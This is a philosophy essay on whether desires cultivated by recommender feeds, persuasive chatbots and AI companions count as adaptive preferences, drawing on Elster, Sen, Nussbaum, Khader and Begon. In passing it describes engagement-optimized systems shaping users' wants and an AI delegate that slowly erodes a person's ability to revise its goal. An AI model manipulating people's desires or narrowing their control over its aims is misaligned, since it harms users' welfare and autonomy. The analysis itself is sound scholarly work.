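# Whether desires cultivated by AI are adaptive preferences

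## Adaptive preferences and desires formed with AI

An adaptive preference is a desire that a person has adjusted to fit what they can get. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who fails to reach some grapes and then says they are sour. Philosophers and economists took up the idea in the early 1980s. They have applied it mostly to poverty and the position of women, to explain why a deprived person's contentment is weak evidence that their life is going well. Recommendation feeds, chatbots and AI companions now also influence what people want, which raises the question of whether the resulting desires are adaptive preferences.

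The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, who used it to criticize utilitarianism, the theory that judges social arrangements by how much satisfaction they produce. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should decide what is just if the available options shaped those wants. By the utilitarian measure, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will never get any, and it is hard to see how an opinion formed that way could justify leaving him without them.

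As Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition, the fable is slightly off as an illustration because the fox mistakenly believes the grapes are sour. A clearer case would be a fox who knows the grapes are ripe but has stopped wanting them. This fox has no false beliefs or unmet desires. His desire changed without his awareness, not because he decided to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

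A person's feasible set consists of the options they can obtain or believe they can obtain. Belief matters because a fox who wrongly thought the vine was too high would still lose his taste for grapes.

### The preference-satisfaction view

Elster's question challenges the preference-satisfaction view, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems could have welfare of their own, traces one of the view's attractions to the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that whatever is good for someone ought to connect with what that person values. The view also appeals to economists because a measure built on preferences spares them from telling people how to live.

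The simplest version of the view that getting what you want makes you better off faces a problem even without the fox example. Someone who wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that they are allergic to cherries, will not be better off for getting it. Some defenders therefore count only the desires that a person would have with better information. This solves the pie case but does little for Holton's revised fox example, in which the fox already has all the information.

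The philosopher Richard Brandt went further and proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a long and repeated confrontation with the facts, without appeals to authority or value-laden language. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum doubts that this procedure is as neutral as Brandt claimed. She argues that he built his own values into it and so reached conclusions he already favoured, such as that adults should not depend much on other people's approval. If she is right, a defender of preference satisfaction can exclude the fox's desire only by relying on some account of what is good for the fox.

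One could also accept that, if satisfaction is all that matters, changing someone's desires to fit the world is as good as fulfilling the desires they already had. Holton's preface sets out Elster's two replies. First, if desires adapt without limit, a theory on which we should satisfy them gives no guidance, because whatever we do will satisfy them. Second, it seems false that the fox did as well without the grapes as he would have done with them.

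### How Sen and Nussbaum used the idea

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) applies the problem to actual deprivation. He describes a person who is "poor, exploited, overworked, and ill" but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen thinks it incredible that such a person is doing well just because he is content. He considers desire no better than contentment as a measure of well-being. People at the bottom of a society often lack the courage to want what others confidently want, and they cope by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". If we judge how well people's lives are going by how far they get what they want, the destitute will therefore seem to be doing rather well, because they have learnt to want so little.

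Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nussbaum reports that 45.6% of widowers rated their own health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India tended to have worse health and nutrition. The survey is weaker evidence about wants than people sometimes assume, because it recorded how people judged their health. The claim that the widows judged wrongly also rests, in Nussbaum's account, on the general condition of widows and not on a check of these particular women.

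Nussbaum's own example is more relevant. Outside Mahabubnagar in Andhra Pradesh, she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to go back. An outside body had deliberately cultivated these new wants. If outside influence alone discredited a want, the women's demand for clean water would be as suspect as their earlier silence.

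Sen and Nussbaum proposed measuring capabilities instead of satisfaction. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something of value, such as being well nourished or getting an education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* contrasts such opportunities with merely formal rights: a child with a legal right to schooling but no school within walking distance lacks the capability. The measure leaves room for choice, since someone who has a capability may decline to use it. But a missing school can still count as a harm even if nobody in the village asks for one.

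Sen and Nussbaum use the idea differently from Elster, who is concerned with how the want changed. Nussbaum objects that many such changes are harmless or even healthy. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and like most people she adjusted her hopes to what she could achieve. She thinks the Andhra Pradesh women are different because they did not want something that every human being has a right to. Sen's cases also include people who never wanted the missing good because they grew up without it, whereas Elster's fox starts out wanting the grapes.

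Adaptive preference is easy to confuse with hedonic adaptation, in which a person gets used to a condition and it no longer hurts or pleases them as much. A person can adapt this way and still want what they lack, as in Sen's example of someone who has learnt to be happy without something they still value.

### Three routes from an AI system to a want

Here, a desire counts as AI-cultivated if an AI system's feed, persuasion or tailored offers helped to create or strengthen it. This definition doesn't settle whether anything is wrong with the desire. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a woman who finds her new favourite album through a music recommender. The algorithm helped shape her taste, and she is presumably better off for it.

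The most familiar route is engagement optimization, which means training or tuning a system to increase clicks, viewing time, return visits or similar behaviour. A recommender picks a few items from a very large pool, the user watches some and skips others, and those choices inform the next selection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out that platforms assume they can learn what users want from what users do. Yet many users seem to regret the time they spend. Kleinberg and his co-authors attribute this problem to the assumption, so even a platform that wished its users well could run into it. Sen criticised the same assumption in economics in the 1970s. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies his objection to recommender systems, arguing that behaviour alone does not reveal a preference and that finding out what people want also requires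 introspection and discussion.

A feed that mistakes a bad habit for a considered preference may leave the person's wants unchanged. A desire is cultivated only if exposure to the feed changes what the person wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this happens routinely, and give the example of YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over one weekend. The example is recognisable, but they offer it as an illustration, without measurements.

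Persuasion in conversation works differently. Kanwal and Tran mention political campaigns that used personal data to target advertisements at voters. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can respond to the particular doubt a person has just voiced and keep answering for as long as the person keeps typing. The person's want changes because they accept a claim or reason, which makes this route the closest to ordinary argument between people, and much will depend on whether the claims were true and the reasons good.

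The remaining route requires no persuasion. An AI system can supply abundant options tailored to one person, and these may suit that person so well that older options lose their appeal. The clearest example is AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes products with human-like avatars, personality traits that the user can set, and the ability to adapt to the user's preferences. Services such as Replika and Character.ai report millions of users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a 2025 estimate by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, that 52% of teenagers in the United States use such companions at least a few times a month. Muldoon and Parke also acknowledge research suggesting that companions may relieve loneliness, so heavy use does not prove harm.

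Real products mix the three routes. For example, a company can tune a companion app for return visits, and the app interacts with users entirely through conversation.

Some economists already treat these developments as a continuation of Sen's and Nussbaum's problem. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that welfare measures based on preferences become fragile once AI systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), shape the preferences they observe. It proposes asking instead whether people have meaningful options, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. This is a decent reason to distrust satisfaction as a measure of welfare, but it doesn't yet show that the wants are adaptive, because parents, schools and advertisers shape preferences too, and nobody calls all of those preferences adaptive.

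### Four cases and the question they raise

Four invented cases make the comparison easier to hold steady.

The resigned worker once wanted schooling but couldn't get it, eventually stopped wanting it, and now reports being content with life as it is. The feed viewer had no particular interest in short videos, but after months of recommendations wants to watch hours of them each night. The persuaded voter had no settled opinion about a policy until a chatbot argued for it, and now wants the government to adopt it. The companion user has an AI companion that is always agreeable, and no longer wants human friends.

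All four people are sincere and would say that the want is their own. The resigned worker's want is a standard adaptive preference on any account. The question is whether the wants of the feed viewer, the persuaded voter and the companion user are a problem for the same reason.

The three AI cases may be bad in ways that can be described without Elster's concept of adaptive preferences. The feed viewer may be short of sleep, the voter may have believed a falsehood, and the companion user may be left badly off if the company shuts down. Calling their desires adaptive adds the more specific claim that getting what they want is no better evidence of how these people are faring, or of what they are owed, than the worker's contentment is in his case.

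The cases differ from the worker's and from one another. The worker lost a want because an option was missing, whereas the feed viewer gained one after options multiplied. The companion user lost a want for human company even though that company was still available. The persuaded voter's want is not mainly about the voter's own life, so it is an awkward fit for a theory of personal welfare, but it clearly falls under Elster's original question about using people's wants to decide what society should do.

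Elster's two replies to the bullet-biter also have different implications for desires formed with AI. The first, that endlessly adaptable wants give no guidance, applies to any process that can change wants freely, whether or not anything is scarce. The second, that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, applies only if the person has gone without some good. Someone moved mainly by the first reply will find it natural to extend the concept of adaptive preferences to AI, while someone moved by the second will want to know what the feed viewer is supposed to have missed.

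There are four main answers to whether the concept of adaptive preference extends to desires cultivated by AI. One is that it does not, because nothing is out of reach for the feed viewer, the voter or the companion user. A second is that it extends to any desire whose satisfaction no longer tracks the person's welfare, which is somewhat similar to the philosopher Serene Khader's definition in terms of basic flourishing. A third is that it extends instead to desires produced by an influence that is unjust or hidden from the person. The fourth is that other concepts, such as manipulation and addiction, explain the AI cases better.

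## The view that it does not extend, because nothing is out of reach

On the strictest reading, "adaptive preference" refers to one process, which can start only when something is out of reach. The term therefore covers the resigned worker but not the feed viewer, who can still read, sleep or go out. Something may well have gone wrong for the viewer, but a strict reader of Elster would say that it is a different problem and needs a different name.

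### How the sour-grapes mechanism works

On Elster's account, a person wants something and discovers, or comes to believe, that they cannot have it. Continuing to want it is painful. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this pain as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash with each other or with the facts. A drive then lowers the value the person puts on the thing, and once they no longer want it, the discomfort goes away. The person does not decide on any of this. Holton, in his preface to Elster, calls the drive a "blind causal mechanism".

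An unavailable option leads someone to adapt their preferences only if it pains them not to have it. Most people cannot own a castle, but they never think about it, so they have no desire for one to get rid of.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, holds that a preference is adaptive if the person has it because of what they believe they cannot have, and not because of the merits of what they can. This is probably the best support for the strict reading. The videos, the recommendations and the months of watching explain why the feed viewer wants hours of short videos, without any appeal to beliefs about what the viewer cannot have.

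The requirement also gives the concept a practical use. If the fox dislikes the grapes because the vine is too high, the obvious remedy is to bring him some. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks that the dislikes Elster had in mind reverse quickly. Once the lover, the promotion or the grapes become available, people easily admit that they wanted them all along. An offer therefore both helps the person and tests the diagnosis. It is not clear what equivalent offer one could make to the feed viewer.

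### Whether people really do this

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. In the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and the Stanford campus. Each person read a forecast, supposedly from a panel of experts with an excellent record. The five versions ran from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

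Republicans who read that Bush would probably lose rated him lower than those who read that he would win, and Democrats did the same with Gore, which is an example of sour grapes. Republicans also rated Gore higher the more likely his victory seemed, an effect known as a "sweet lemon". Democrats showed a weaker effect of this kind towards Bush, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The forecasts made no clear difference to independents and undecided voters.

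A forecast also tells people what other voters think, so some of the partisans may have adopted the majority's opinion. Kay and colleagues raised this problem and designed a second study to avoid it. They told 203 Stanford undergraduates that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition at 20%, 50% or 80%. Each student read about either an increase or a decrease, which was either very large or small. The students liked a large cut less when it was unlikely and minded a large increase less when it was likely. With small changes, the odds had no detectable effect on the ratings.

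The students may not have fully believed the numbers. When a separate group of 183 read the same statements and rated how likely the change was on a nine-point scale, the average was 4.26 for the 20% version, 4.63 for the 50% version and 6.00 for the 80% version. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people respond when they are sure they cannot have something, which is the fox's situation.

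There is a bigger gap between these studies and Elster's account. The experimenters changed how likely an outcome looked and measured how much people said they would like it. They did not measure frustration, check whether it eased, or ask participants if they had noticed any change in themselves. Each person also saw only one version, so the studies compared groups rather than tracking changes in any one person's preference.

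Earlier results were mixed but fairly encouraging for Elster. Kay and colleagues describe a 1982 lottery experiment by Pyszczynski, in which people who thought they had a good chance of winning found the prize more attractive than people who thought their chance was poor, but only if the prize was large. McGuire and McGuire found no such effect in 1991, when they asked students to list the good and bad consequences of various events, including a rise in ticket prices for major sports, which may not have mattered much to them. If people adapt only to outcomes they care about, that fits the idea that frustration drives the process.

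*Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, in which people made more of the upsides of a change once it had taken effect than while they were still expecting it. One of the changes was a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco. The results suggest that an actual constraint affects people's attitudes more than an expected one.

Another set of experiments is harder to use as evidence for sour grapes. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected one's to go down, which could mean that choosing changed what people wanted. But ratings are imprecise. Two items with the same score are seldom equally attractive to the person, and the choice reveals which one they already liked better.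 The second ratings will then tend to move apart even if nobody's preference has changed. The tuition study avoids this problem because the students did not choose anything. Even if choosing does change preferences, people in these experiments are devaluing something they rejected themselves, whereas sour grapes involves devaluing something one could not have.

There is decent evidence that people think less of a good outcome when it looks unlikely, provided they care about it. There is much less evidence that they do this to relieve frustration and without noticing.

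### What Elster distinguishes it from

Elster distinguishes adaptation from several other ways that people's wants change. One is counteradaptive preference, in which a person wants something more because they cannot have it. *The Market and the Forum* gives the examples of the greener grass across the fence and the forbidden fruit. Here too the feasible set shapes the want, but it makes the frustration worse. The tuition study could have found this effect, since some psychological theories predict that people value an option more as it becomes scarcer.

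The fox changed what he wanted because of what he could do. Precommitment works the other way, because the person's wants shape the options. Ulysses knew that he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast.

In addiction, use creates the craving, and nothing has to be missing at the start. Addicts also often struggle against what they want. Ainslie notes in *Dangers of Willpower* that they may even try to restrict their own future choices. The fox feels no such conflict about his opinion of the grapes.

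A preference can also change because the person has learnt something by experience. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, give the example of someone on holiday who finds a kayak at their beach house, takes it out and discovers that they love ocean kayaking. Similarly, there would be no reason to discount the opinion of a fox who had eaten the grapes and found them sour.

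In manipulation, unlike in the fox's case, someone else shapes the desire, usually for their own purposes. Elster mentions the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that politicians do this to voters.

Character planning is the hardest to separate from adaptation, because in both cases people adjust their wants to what they can get. The supposed difference is that the planner does it on purpose. Elster thinks such planning can be fully compatible with autonomy, and Stoic training is the standard example. Breakey argues that more ordinary efforts should count too, such as burning old photographs to get over someone. Many cases fall between planning and adaptation, and awareness alone probably cannot sort them. Colburn points out that hunger and tiredness also produce wants without a conscious decision, and nobody thinks the worse of those wants. He repairs the account with the idea of covert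 influence, which underlies one of the rival answers to the AI question.

Awareness would be a poor test for another reason. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive Illusions*, start from research showing that subtle outside influences often shift people's preferences, and propose that people have the illusion that they wanted the same thing all along. If they are right, people fail to notice many kinds of preference change, so failing to notice a change does little to show that the new preference is adaptive.

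Elster also says that adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people change their wants more than their situation requires. A worker who cannot get schooling might come to despise books in general, including those in the free library. A character planner can stop at the right point. He adds that adaptation usually downgrades what is out of reach, while character planning upgrades what is within reach.

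As Colburn says, it would be uncharitable to treat these marks as a definition, and the experiments give a reason to be careful with the second. The Republicans who warmed to Gore and the students who came round to higher fees both upgraded something during a short questionnaire, with no sign of a deliberate plan. So a person can come to like what they are going to get anyway without having planned to.

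### The three AI cases compared with the worker

The table takes the four cases as the report first described them, with no extra history.

| | Resigned worker | Feed viewer | Persuaded voter | Companion user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is out of reach | Schooling | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; human friends are still available |
| Frustration to relieve | Yes | None | None | None |
| How the want changed | It shrank | It grew | It appeared | It shrank for people and grew for the companion |
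| What an offer might bring back | The want for schooling | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, since the offer already stands |
| Closest of Elster's other kinds | Not needed | Addiction | Manipulation or learning | No good match |

The feed viewer is the easiest case for the strict reading. By overshooting, Elster means going further than a constraint requires, and the viewer faces no constraint, so wanting more videos than are worth watching doesn't count. The want also has ordinary explanations. Chapman and Gneezy describe how people grow to like things through repeated exposure, and how a habit can continue regardless of its results, as when someone cycles home out of routine on an evening when they were supposed to go out to dinner. Their examples are about exercise and food, but someone could plausibly open a video app in the same way.

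They also suggest a thought experiment in which a person can press a button to get the result of an activity without doing it. If the viewer would happily press a button that removed boredom, then months of recommendations have taught them a way to deal with boredom rather than given them a taste for short videos. If they would still rather watch, the taste is real. Neither answer makes the desire an adaptive preference. It looks more like an addiction if the viewer keeps deleting and reinstalling the app.

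Elster could still object to the viewer's want. In *The Market and the Forum*, he lists adaptation as one of several ways a preference can fail to be autonomous, along with conformity, an obsession with novelty, and fitting one's wants to "what one has been doing in the past". The last two plausibly describe the feed viewer. The strict reading concerns which defect the want has, so someone who holds it can still think the want is a bad guide to policy.

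The persuaded voter started with no settled opinion, so there was no earlier want for a drive to suppress. Whether the case is closer to manipulation or to learning depends on what the chatbot told the voter. Elster is largely sympathetic to the idea that public debate improves people's preferences, partly because nobody can argue in public that a policy should go ahead just because it benefits them. But in a private conversation, the chatbot can appeal to the voter's own interests without having to defend the policy to anyone else.

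A strict reader would have to count one version of this case as adaptive. In this version, the chatbot never argues that the policy is good but keeps telling the voter that it is bound to happen. If a voter who disliked the policy then comes to favor it, that is the sweet-lemon effect, and the method is close to the one Kay and colleagues used with their forecasts. A strict reader therefore cannot conclude that AI persuasion never produces adaptive preferences, and has to check whether the voter changed their mind because of the reasons given or because the alternative seemed hopeless.

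The companion user is the most difficult case. The user's desire to see friends really has shrunk, and further than it needed to, since a person can enjoy an AI companion and still want to see friends. The case therefore seems to have both of Elster's marks. But it lacks the right cause, because human friends are still available. The user lost interest in them after finding something easier, just as someone who buys a car may stop wanting to take the bus even though the buses still run.

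None of Elster's other categories fits this case well. The user has come to value something within reach more highly, as a character planner would, but without planning to. It could be addiction, though nothing in the description suggests a struggle or a craving. The rating experiments may be a closer comparison, since participants seem to think less of what they have turned down, but it is uncertain how much of that effect is real.

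The verdict could change if the user had spent years trying to make friends, failed, and then decided that human company was overrated. That case would be as close to the fox as anything in Sen or Nussbaum. The AI companion would have made the change more comfortable without being its original cause. Two people could use the same app and express the same lack of interest in human friends while only one of them had an adaptive preference. Someone applying the strict reading would need to know what each of them wanted before and why they stopped wanting it.

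### An objection from circularity

The most serious objection is that the strict reading leaves out what made the fox's case troubling. Keeping the grapes from him produced the distaste that is supposed to excuse keeping them from him. If a video platform's feed produced people's desire for it, the platform seems to argue in the same circle when it defends the feed on the grounds that people want it. Elster's original question was also broad enough to cover wants shaped by something other than scarcity.

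A strict reader can answer that this kind of circular defence is too common to be the whole problem. The government in Andhra Pradesh could defend its programme by citing the village women's demand for clean water, and few people would object, even though the programme helped create that demand. Schools could defend themselves in the same way. The fox's case is worse because he has also gone without the grapes, and his distaste hides that loss.

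This answer shows that a circle is not enough to discredit a want and that there must also be a loss, but it doesn't show that the loss has to come from an option the person could not get. The feed viewer may have lost sleep or an interest in reading, even though sleep and books were available all along. To exclude the viewer, the strict reader has to rely on the definition, which requires the want to be a response to something unavailable. That is a reasonable way to use the term, and it keeps the link to a process that experiments partly support, but it won't persuade someone who cares mainly about the loss.

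### The premise about abundance

The strict reading excludes the AI cases only if AI systems add new options and leave the old ones within reach. People must also realise that the old options are still there, because a person's feasible set depends partly on belief. This is plausible for a viewer who can close the app and pick up a book, but less so for a user of an AI companion who has come to believe that no human being would put up with them. If an abundance of new options can hide a lack like this one, the sour-grapes mechanism can still operate, and some AI-cultivated desires would be adaptive even by Elster's definition.

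## The view that it extends when satisfaction stops tracking welfare

On the strict reading, whether a preference is adaptive depends on what caused it. Other philosophers start from the worry people had about the fox and the village women, that their contentment was poor evidence of how they were doing. If that is the problem, it matters much less whether a want came from an unreachable option, a habit or a recommendation algorithm, and the desires of the feed viewer and the companion user become serious candidates for adaptive preferences.

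Satisfaction can also be poor evidence of welfare for more ordinary reasons. The person with the unsuspected cherry allergy wants a slice of cherry pie that will make them ill, but nobody would call that desire adaptive. Philosophers who take this approach therefore add conditions about the circumstances in which the desire arose and whether it would survive better ones.

### Khader's definition

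The most developed definition of this kind comes from the philosopher Serene Khader, who was thinking about development programmes for poor women. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book of that name, quotes it in full. It has three clauses:

- The preference is "inconsistent with basic flourishing".
- The person formed it under conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
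- We believe that people might change it if they examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

Khader calls a preference that meets all three "inappropriately adaptive". Her definition drops most of Elster's requirements. The person may know exactly how the want arose, may have reasoned well, and need not have downgraded anything. If the resigned worker had deliberately talked himself out of wanting an education, Elster would call that character planning, and possibly healthy, but for Khader it could still be an adaptive preference if going without schooling is bad enough for him. She even avoids claiming that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she does not want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

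Her wording has varied, and the philosopher Jessica Begon quotes two later versions in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (2020). One requires the conditions to be "unjust". The other requires that the preference "would disappear upon exposure to superior conditions and/or information", which is much stronger than requiring that people might change it. These differences matter a good deal for a video app, though hardly at all for a village without clean water.

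### Why welfare and not autonomy

Khader resists the view that the problem with adaptive preferences is a lack of autonomy, meaning that the person has not really decided for themselves. She thinks this view assumes, without evidence, that deprived people reflect on their behaviour less than everyone else, which also makes it easier to discount what they say. She also finds it morally objectionable that some theories of autonomy would have aid workers encourage people to abandon their existing values.

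The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that even if it is wrong to tell people to abandon their culture, it does not follow that their preferences are autonomous. That seems right, but another argument for Khader's side does not depend on what it is respectful to tell people. Begon compares attitudes to female genital cutting. Nobody worries about a woman who has never thought about it and does not want it, but people do worry about a woman who chooses it after careful thought because she cannot marry without it and cannot support herself unless she marries. A test of how carefully each woman reflected would wrongly raise concern about the first woman's preference and not the second's.

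The same is true of the feed viewer. Going to bed at eleven out of unthinking habit is not a problem that needs a name, and watching until four in the morning leaves viewers equally tired whether or not they have thoughtful reasons for it.

### Begon's test based on capabilities

Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, argues that the debate has conflated whether a preference is a good guide to the person's own interests with whether it is a good guide to what they are owed. She calls a preference "well-being adaptive" if the person would be better off giving it up and getting what they then wanted instead. She calls it "justice adaptive" if they formed it without at least a minimum level of the central capabilities, which are the opportunities that people from many cultures could agree are necessary for a flourishing life.

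A preference can be a poor guide to someone's welfare without being a poor guide to what they are owed, and vice versa. The fox would be better off if he wanted the grapes and could reach them, but nobody owes him grapes. A poor mother who would rather go hungry than see her children go hungry may be judging her own interests correctly, but that doesn't mean she is entitled to less food. A kidnap victim who has grown attached to the kidnapper has a preference that is adaptive in both senses.

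For Begon, whether a preference is reliable depends on more than its content. A monk and a woman in a patriarchal society might both want a life without material comforts. If the monk knew about other ways of living, could have chosen them and was under no pressure, his preference is reliable, while hers may not be.

One of Begon's examples comes close to describing a recommender system. Someone may prefer the music they happen to have heard, without realising that exposure is why they like it, and might gain from trying something else. Begon thinks such a preference can be well-being adaptive, though it is not a concern of justice. Much of what a feed does to people's tastes could be of this kind. But she also thinks nearly everyone has some well-being adaptive preferences, so the diagnosis is not very alarming and does not by itself justify interference.

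Begon only partly agrees with Khader. Both hold that nobody can identify the preferences that matter for justice without saying which goods matter. But Begon's account of well-being adaptation relies on Colburn's idea of covert influence, and her 2020 chapter treats all adaptive preferences as lacking autonomy, though often because people's circumstances leave them no acceptable alternative rather than because they reason badly.

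### Whether the wants conflict with basic flourishing

Whether the feed viewer's want meets Khader's first clause depends on details that the case leaves open. Someone who watches three hours of videos instead of television has lost nothing needed for basic flourishing. If the want regularly keeps the viewer up late enough to damage their health, it conflicts with basic flourishing.

The companion user looks like the stronger case, because emotional attachment is one of Nussbaum's central capabilities and this person no longer wants human friends. But the user could reply that they are attached to the companion. Begon argues similarly that the capability to use one's senses does not require all five, and that deaf people exercise it differently but no less fully. To reject the comparison, one would have to name something basic that friends provide and the companion does not. Plausible candidates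 are disagreeing with you, needing your help in return, and driving you to hospital. The always agreeable companion in the example does none of these, so the clause probably applies, but this still has to be argued.

Khader also describes ways of misdiagnosing people, and each has a counterpart in cases involving AI. One is to treat a person's choice as their considered preference when they are only making the best of a bad situation. Someone who works nights in a town where they know nobody may prefer a companion chatbot to silence but not to friends. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests calling such cases choices made under bad conditions, since there is nothing wrong with the preference itself, and that seems to describe this user better.

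Another mistake is to overlook a trade-off. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection to avoid angering the husband she depends on for money and safety. She does not undervalue her health. Similarly, a parent who watches videos until two in the morning may be giving up sleep for the only free time they have. Khader also warns against mistaking an unfamiliar way of living for a deprived one. Some people, for example, like being alone. The company's usage data might look the same in all these cases.

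### Whether a well-stocked feed can be a bad condition

Only the clause on conditions needs reinterpreting. Khader had poverty and oppression in mind, but the feed viewer has a phone, free evenings and more to watch than anyone could finish. If "conditions" means material and political circumstances, the viewer's desire formed under good conditions and is not an adaptive preference.

But the definition concerns whether conditions support flourishing, not whether options are scarce. On this broader reading, an environment with many good options can still fail to support flourishing. An engagement-optimized feed, for example, may contain excellent things but keep showing viewers the least worthwhile ones, if those are what people keep watching.

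The broader reading is at serious risk of circularity. If the only evidence that the feed is a bad environment is that viewers end up wanting too much of it, then any harmful desire counts as proof that it formed under bad conditions. Khader does not count a taste for life-threatening sports as adaptive if the person developed it under decent conditions. But a critic who judged conditions by their results could reply that a mountain town full of climbing shops must be a bad environment too, and Khader could no longer exclude the tastes people develop there.

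This requires an independent measure of conditions. Begon's test provides one, based on the opportunities the person had when they formed the want. Capability theorists distinguish a starving person, who cannot eat, from a fasting person, who can. The feed viewer seems to be like the fasting person, able to sleep but choosing not to. The case would change if the months of watching had left the viewer unable to act on a decision to stop, since practical reason is also a central capability. Even then, Begon's test is hard to apply, because it concerns what was missing when the person formed the want, and this viewer lost the ability to stop only afterwards.

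The test better fits a companion user who started young, such as someone who has relied on an AI companion since the age of eleven, has never had a close friend, and at twenty sees no point in having one. Begon counts a person's rejection of a central capability as reliable only if they have had the chance to exercise it. If this person never really had that chance, their preference is justice adaptive, even if many potential friends now live nearby. The companion user described earlier wanted human friends before losing interest. If that user did have human friends, Begon would have no reason to discount their preference on grounds of justice.

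The persuaded voter mostly falls outside both definitions, because wanting a policy does not usually conflict with one's own basic flourishing, and the voter had the central capabilities all along. Begon notes that in some theories of justice, people's views about which misfortunes are worth insuring against help determine what the state owes everyone. If people stopped thinking that mental illness was worth insuring against, these theories would no longer justify help for those who have it. A chatbot that persuaded most voters that mental illness was not worth insuring against could therefore do great harm without giving any of them an adaptive preference in Begon's sense.

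### What evidence the clause on change would demand

Khader's last clause requires some reason to believe that people might change the want under better conditions. The government programme in Andhra Pradesh came close to testing whether they would.

A comparable study of companion app users would have to offer some of them the company of people who are glad to see them, for long enough to get past the awkward stage, while a similar group carried on as before. The researchers should leave the app available to everyone, because users who lost it might decide that they had never liked it much. That would be sour grapes and would prove nothing about the original desire. For the feed viewer, a cleaner comparison would keep the same library of videos and change only the ranking, perhaps to favour whatever viewers say the next morning they were glad to have watched.

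Months with a feed may give someone a taste for short videos, just as months in a choir may give them a taste for singing. Such changes would show only that surroundings affect what people want. The village case is more persuasive because women who had known both situations preferred the new one. Researchers would want to know whether people who have lived both with and without the feed, and can still choose either, tend to settle on the same option regardless of which they tried first.

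If Khader's definition requires only that people might change the want, it would be enough for a moderate share of people in such a study to change it. If the want has to disappear, the result would need to be much more uniform. This stronger wording could also exclude some of the most complete adaptations. Begon imagines a disabled person who has so thoroughly absorbed the idea that university is not for people like them that no amount of reflection would shift it. If better conditions did not shift it either, the stronger wording would not count the person's preference as adaptive. Nor would it count the preferences of users whom a companion app had left permanently uninterested in other people. The weaker wording handles these cases better because it concerns what people might come to think and does not require every individual to change.

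### Appeals to flourishing in work on AI

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* explicitly applies the welfare-based argument to AI. It warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", and denies that satisfying an induced preference amounts to flourishing. One of its examples is an AI delegate that pursues the goal a person gave it while gradually reducing the person's ability to change that goal. The paper instead proposes measuring value by how much something adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. It also sets floors, so that more convenient entertainment cannot make up for the loss of a community's basic health.

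The argument relies on autonomy more than it first appears to. The paper contrasts an induced preference with a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and still open to revision. But an induced preference can also meet all three conditions, as the village women's demand for clean water presumably did. The contrast therefore separates good cases from bad ones by information, endorsement and the freedom to change one's mind, which are conditions of autonomy. These would give the clause on conditions the independent measure it needs, but they would also bring back the appeal to autonomy that Khader tried to keep out. The paper is conceptual, so it does not measure how often AI-induced preferences are bad for people.

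Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, had already made the negative half of the case. AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in line with human values, and they criticise the common assumption that this means satisfying people's preferences. Developers often infer those preferences from behaviour with a model called Boltzmann rationality:

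P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the utility they can expect from it. The number β represents how reliably they choose what is best by their own standards. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. A system that applies this model to the feed viewer will treat long hours of watching as a sign of high utility. If the feed itself created the appetite, the estimate of U still goes up, because no term in the equation represents where the appetite came from.

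More behavioural data would not fix this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that behaviour, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people choose what they like least. Establishing whether satisfying a want is good for the person therefore requires something other than behaviour.

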